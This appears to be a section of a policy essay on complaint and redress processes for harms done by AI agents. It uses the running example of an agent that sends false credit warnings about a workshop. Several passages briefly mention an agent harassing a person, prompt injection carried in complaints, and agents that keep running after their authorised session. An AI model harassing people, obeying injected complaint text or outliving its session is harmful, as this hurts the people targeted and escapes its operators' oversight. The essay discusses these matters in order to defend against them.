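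The best-known general standard for complaints processes is in the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles apply to anyone a company harms, including people who are not its customers. Under the principles, a complaints process should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent, compatible with human rights, and a source of lessons for preventing future harm. A company that runs its own process should also consult the people likely to use it and try to settle complaints through dialogue. These criteria set no target for how many wrongs a process should repair, so a company could appear to meet most of them while correcting very little.

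### Notice and an identifier

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask what someone needs to know to challenge an automated decision. A popular answer is a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". They imagine that a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. An explanation that mentioned her debt-to-income ratio would reveal the mistake. But many other explanations would be just as true and no use to her, and the bank chooses which one she gets. It would be simpler and more reliable for the bank to ask Aisha to check its records.

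The construction company could do the same by sending the workshop the court notice the agent relied on and the registration number in the company's own file. The owner could then see that the numbers differ without knowing how the agent works. But notifying people will not by itself produce many complaints, as the low appeal rate in Medicare Advantage shows.

The notice also needs a reference number. Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each action an identifier and showing different readers different views of the same record. The owner would see a short summary, while an auditor who looked up the same number would see the permissions, the policy in force and any human overrides.

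Other proposals would make agents identifiable. Chan and Kolt (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, suggest a separate ID for each running instance, such as a single chat session, so that people know whom to investigate or ask for a shutdown. They think IDs are most warranted for systems that could have a large impact, for example by contacting people or moving money. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds "identity binding", which links an agent to a legally responsible person or company. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it to someone with a claim, but it is still an open question who could ask for it and on what grounds. Such an intermediary might have helped Scott Shambaugh, who could reach the agent that attacked him but not its operator.

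Official and industry guidance has begun to include these ideas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for verifiable identifiers and for organisations to decide what happens to an agent's credentials if the agent keeps running after the session in which a user authorised it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging every step and deciding in advance which role is accountable, so that nobody has to identify a single decisive actor afterwards. Under that rule, the credit manager could be responsible for the workshop's complaint even if the software firm had designed the faulty name matching.

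Someone who deploys an agent to harass people is unlikely to register it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace such agents without registration. An authorised body places distinctive content where the agent will read it, then asks the company that hosts the underlying AI model to search a short period of its logs for that content. In the paper's tests, this reliably identified the responsible session. But the method works only if the agent still reads what outsiders write, and it cannot trace agents that run entirely on their operators' own computers.

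The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says it is too early to tell whether identity schemes will work at scale. They also become useful only once many organisations recognise the same IDs. *How to Count AIs* adds that one incident can involve dozens of models, copies and subagents, so it may be unclear what an ID should refer to. These problems need not delay the workshop's complaint. The warning already names the construction company, so a reference number for the action would help the owner more than an ID for the agent.

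### From complaint to correction

The owner then has to find somewhere to complain. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, notes that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to send reports. The organisations that receive reports do not routinely share them, so whoever finds a flaw has to notify each affected organisation separately. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres like those in computer security. People would submit a standard report once, and developers and government agencies would subscribe to the subjects that concern them.

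A centre like this could pass the workshop's report to the construction company, its software supplier and the model's developer. But flaw reporting is designed to get flaws fixed, so the supplier could correct its name matching for every customer and still leave the false warning in four inboxes. The centre would therefore have to treat the report as two requests with separate deadlines, one to fix the software and one to repair the workshop's loss.

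Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to start a review (the "triggering standard") from the evidence needed to reverse the decision (the "overturn standard"). A sincere letter from the owner might meet only the triggering standard, while two different registration numbers should meet both. A low triggering standard helps people who can see that something is wrong but don't have the operator's records.

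During the review, the company could stop the agent from sending further warnings about the workshop and suspend the existing one. Let *p* be the share of complaints that are valid. A suspension reduces expected harm if

*p* × (harm from leaving a false warning in force) > (1 − *p*) × (harm from suspending a true one).

In the earlier invented example, 400 of 1,380 complaints were valid. Suspending every disputed warning would then be worthwhile if, during the review, a false warning did more than 980/400, or 2.45, times as much harm as suspending a true one. Marking the warning "disputed" would be a compromise. It would be less risky for partner firms, because they could still be careful, but it would help the workshop less, since the timber merchant might still refuse credit.

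*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) sets out the fullest design for the review, based on a systematic survey of research on AI systems that people can challenge. It recommends five features: safeguards against harmful behaviour, ways for people to correct or override decisions, explanations, human review on request, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. It also recommends six practices for developers and operators, from involving affected people early on to oversight by third parties. A reviewer should have the authority to change the decision and more information than the AI system supplied.

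*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) proposes letting people who lose an internal appeal take it to an outside body that has a guaranteed right to see the relevant records and a remit the company cannot restrict. One reason for going outside the company, given in the official commentary on the UN principles, is that a business cannot legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide its outcome alone. Appeals Centre Europe shows why access to records matters, since it usually had to rule without seeing the disputed content.

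There is much less evidence that these designs work than that their parts are necessary. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) acknowledges that nobody had validated the framework by Alfrink and colleagues, and that it lacked examples for practitioners. Abiri mainly wants the public to see the authority behind AI systems as legitimate, which a complaint channel could achieve without correcting many errors. But Abiri also warns against "theatrical" appeals and insists on remedies that change both the outcome and the rules.

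As a remedy, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes "rollbacks", tools for cancelling or reversing what an agent has done. The construction company could roll back the entry in its own file. For the emails, it would have to send corrections, check that they arrived, and perhaps pay for the cancelled order. Unlike agent IDs, rollbacks are useful even if only one operator adopts them. The company could start now by keeping a list of who receives each warning.

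Finally, the company should change what the agent may do. Shi and DiFranzo argue that permissions should specify people as well as resources, because access to a shared calendar does not imply authority to cancel someone else's meeting. Similarly, the company could let the agent update its own files but not email others about a firm until the registration numbers match. Otherwise it would repeat Facebook's mistake of restoring Lance Brown Eyes's name while keeping the process that had rejected it.

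The company should also search its logs for other firms with the same mismatch, as OpenAI searched for other affected services after the Hugging Face break-in. If 40 of the 100 false warnings in the first repair-rate example had come from confusing similar names, one upheld complaint could lead to 40 corrections. This may be a complaint's most valuable effect, because it helps firms that never heard about their warnings.

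### Choices with no perfect answer

**Before or after the action.** The company could contact the workshop two days before warning anyone else. That would have prevented all the damage in this case, but a firm that really had defaulted would get two more days to buy timber on credit. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that the harder an action is to repair, the more independent checking it needs beforehand. By that standard, the company should hear from suppliers before it emails other firms, but it can make entries in its own file first and hear from suppliers afterwards.

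Suppliers could also have a say even earlier, when the company decides how much evidence a warning requires. Alfrink and colleagues recommend involving affected people during development but caution that a single consultation can turn into "participation theater". Another precaution, suggested by the Indonesian village vote, is to let suppliers propose options as well as choose among them.

Publicity made complaints more effective in the Chinese factory experiment, but it could also spread false reports like the one about the workshop. Alfrink and colleagues favour publicising cases so that people can compare their treatment and find others in the same position. One compromise would be to keep each complaint private for, say, ten days, then add it to an anonymous public count, sorted by type of error, if it is still unresolved.

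Individual complaints suit disputes about facts that only one firm can supply, such as its registration number, while collective complaints suit disputes about the rules. A trade association can spread the cost of expertise over many small firms. To help wronged suppliers find each other, the operator could ask each complainant for permission to share their contact details with others who report the same kind of error.

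**Human or AI reviewers.** Some scholars whom Alfrink and colleagues review argue that a machine cannot handle a real dispute, because the person deserves a discussion about why the decision was justified. This argument is good when the dispute is about whether the company should circulate warnings at all, but weak when it is about registration numbers, which software can compare almost instantly.

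The greater danger is that an AI reviewer repeats the agent's mistake. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a reviewer can share an agent's blind spots if it uses the same model, context and evidence. Alfrink and colleagues describe an alternative in which a second automated system, outside the organisation, checks decisions and refers disagreements to a human. For the workshop, it would be sensible to let software correct obvious mismatches at once but require a person to approve every rejection. People make mistakes too, so the operator should test both kinds of reviewer on the same cases.

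Charging complainants to fund the complaint channel would deter small firms, which probably complain too little already. But if someone other than the operator paid for corrections, the operator would have less reason to prevent errors. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* discusses this problem, known as moral hazard, and suggests insurance under which users of agents pay premiums and part of each loss. The independent reviewer needs income that does not depend on pleasing operators. A regulator could collect a levy based on how many high-stakes actions each operator's agents take, and assign the cases itself.

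Helping people to complain also costs money. Huang and Grote recommend case workers, who would know the system and past disputes and could spot a fact whose importance the complainant had missed. They don't say how much expense is tolerable. A supplier that an agent had ranked ninth out of ten for unclear reasons would probably need a case worker, though the workshop's owner could manage without one.

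### Floods, false complaints, leaks and delay

AI can write a convincing complaint in seconds, so an operator might receive thousands of them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests tying reports to verified identities to reduce spurious ones. The action number offers a simpler defence. If the company accepts only one open complaint per warning, and only from the firm named in that warning, open complaints cannot outnumber warnings. Firms that never received a notice would need another way to complain, such as forwarding the email they had seen. Rejecting complaints because AI wrote them would be a mistake, since AI may help a joiner with no lawyer make a clear case.

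Other complaints will come from firms that have defaulted and want to hide it. The two standards of evidence help here, because an unsupported complaint can start a review without getting the warning withdrawn. The company can also penalise forged documents without penalising people whose honest complaints fail. Huang and Grote acknowledge that explaining how a system decides helps people to manipulate it, and that privileged people are better placed to do so. This is a serious problem for a credit score, which people can raise by rearranging their finances, but hardly a problem for a registration number.

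A complaints channel could also leak private data belonging to the principal or someone else. A competitor might pose as the workshop to find out whether it was in financial trouble. The company should therefore send details only to the workshop's registered address, and show its owner only the entry about the workshop. Alfrink and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party inspect any secret material on which a dispute depends. Huang and Grote would let people test how different facts would change a decision, but only a limited number of times, because unlimited questions could expose personal data or let someone reconstruct the model.

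Attackers could also use complaints for prompt injection, so whatever software reads them should not have the agent's power to send emails or change files.

The last objection is that reviews cause delay. Few actions would need to wait, because most affect nobody outside the company or are easy to reverse. Abiri recommends short, published deadlines and says that silence from the company should not count as a denial. The complaint should not automatically succeed either, because firms in default would then benefit from a backlog. If the company missed its deadline, the case could go to the outside reviewer while the warning stayed marked as disputed. Shi and DiFranzo add that an operator must keep evidence long enough for people to discover the harm. It can then delete most records on schedule and keep only those in dispute.

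### Testing whether complaints change anything

An auditor can test a channel by submitting complaints whose correct answers are already known. With the agreement of the construction company's directors, the auditor could register test firms and have the agent email warnings about them to addresses the auditor controls. Half the warnings would be false, and half would match a default in the test records. The auditor would then dispute all of them without telling the reviewers which complaints were tests.

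The table shows three imaginary channels that each receive 50 valid and 50 invalid complaints.

| | Valid complaints upheld | Invalid complaints upheld | All complaints upheld | Gap between valid and invalid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewer weighs the evidence | 40 | 10 | 50% | 60 points |
| Reviewer ignores the evidence | 25 | 25 | 50% | 0 points |
| Company always gives way | 50 | 50 | 100% | 0 points |

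The first two channels uphold the same share of complaints, and only the gap in uphold rates between the two kinds of complaint shows that one channel does no better than chance. With just 50 complaints of each kind, chance could produce a gap of up to about 20 percentage points in either direction, so a small gap would mean little.

The auditor could also submit complaints with identical evidence, some from what appears to be a large firm with a lawyer and others from a small firm without one. If the large firm won more often, the reviewers would be responding to pressure. Because the auditor controls the inboxes, it could see whether anyone had received a correction when the company replied that it had "taken appropriate action".

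Somebody has to check a random sample of the agent's actions to estimate how many real firms never learn of their warnings, because planted complaints cannot show this. Operators should then publish the estimated number of wrongful actions alongside the numbers of notices, complaints, reversals and completed remedies. Abiri proposes a public register that would also list rule changes resulting from appeals. Percentages without counts would not be enough, as some American health insurers' reports show.

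A seal of approval would be a poor substitute for these figures. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study by Edelman found that websites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. Certifying complaint channels might similarly attract operators whose channels are inactive.

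The best test of whether complaints change an agent is how often the same error recurs. After a company upholds a workshop's complaint that the company's agent confused similar names in a warning, an auditor can count how many of every 1,000 later warnings contain that error. Counting new complaints would be misleading because they also fall when people give up complaining. The error rate may fall for other reasons, particularly after an unusually bad month, so the auditor should compare the agent with similar ones whose operators have not yet made the same fix.

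### A trial that measures fairness and repair separately

The most informative experiment would separate the effect of being heard from the effect of having the case reviewed. Researchers could work with a software firm that supplies agents to more than a hundred companies that monitor their suppliers, and randomly divide those companies into four groups. They would assign whole companies rather than individual suppliers, because a reviewer who learned to compare registration numbers for one supplier would probably do the same for the next. Every company would notify the firms named in its warnings and give them an action number.

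| | No new review | Independent review |
|---|---|---|
| **No conversation** | The company's existing process | A reviewer rechecks the records without hearing from the supplier |
| **Conversation** | An employee listens, after explaining that the call cannot change the decision | A reviewer hears the supplier and must consider its evidence |

The employee who cannot change the decision would tell suppliers so, to avoid misleading anyone in this trial. All suppliers would keep access to the existing process and their right to sue.

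Researchers would measure perceived fairness by surveying a random sample of the notified suppliers, including those that did not complain, before and after they learned the result. Auditors who did not know which group a company belonged to would measure the repair rate. After 30 days, they would examine a random sample of the company's warnings and ask the recipients of each false one whether they had received a correction. The auditors would then correct any false warnings that remained. Because they would not look at the warnings earlier, they would never knowingly leave a supplier with a false one. They would also count true warnings that the company had withdrawn by mistake.

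If the conversation raised fairness ratings but not repairs, it would have the same effect as placebo participation, though without the deception. If review increased repairs equally with and without a conversation, the operator's records would already contain what the reviewer needed, and automatic checks might do the same job for less money. If review led to more repairs when suppliers could speak, the suppliers would be adding information that the records lacked. Comparing the two review groups is the most direct test of whether being heard changes what happens.

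Measuring repair would take a much larger study than measuring satisfaction. Researchers would need roughly 145 suppliers per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in fairness ratings of a third of a standard deviation, about the size in the creativity contests. For the same chance of detecting a rise in the repair rate from 6 to 12 per cent, they would need about 350 false warnings per group. If 2 per cent of warnings were false, auditors would have to check 17,500 warnings per group to find that many. Both samples would need to be larger in practice, because suppliers of the same company have similar experiences. A trial just large enough for the survey could therefore show that suppliers were happier but miss a doubling of the repair rate.

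The auditors could reduce their work by checking a larger share of the warnings that are likely to be wrong, such as those about firms with common names, and adjusting the results for the uneven sampling. Recruitment would be harder to fix. Companies that let auditors read their agents' logs probably treat their suppliers better than companies that refuse, so the trial might provide little evidence about operators with the worst records unless a regulator required them to take part.
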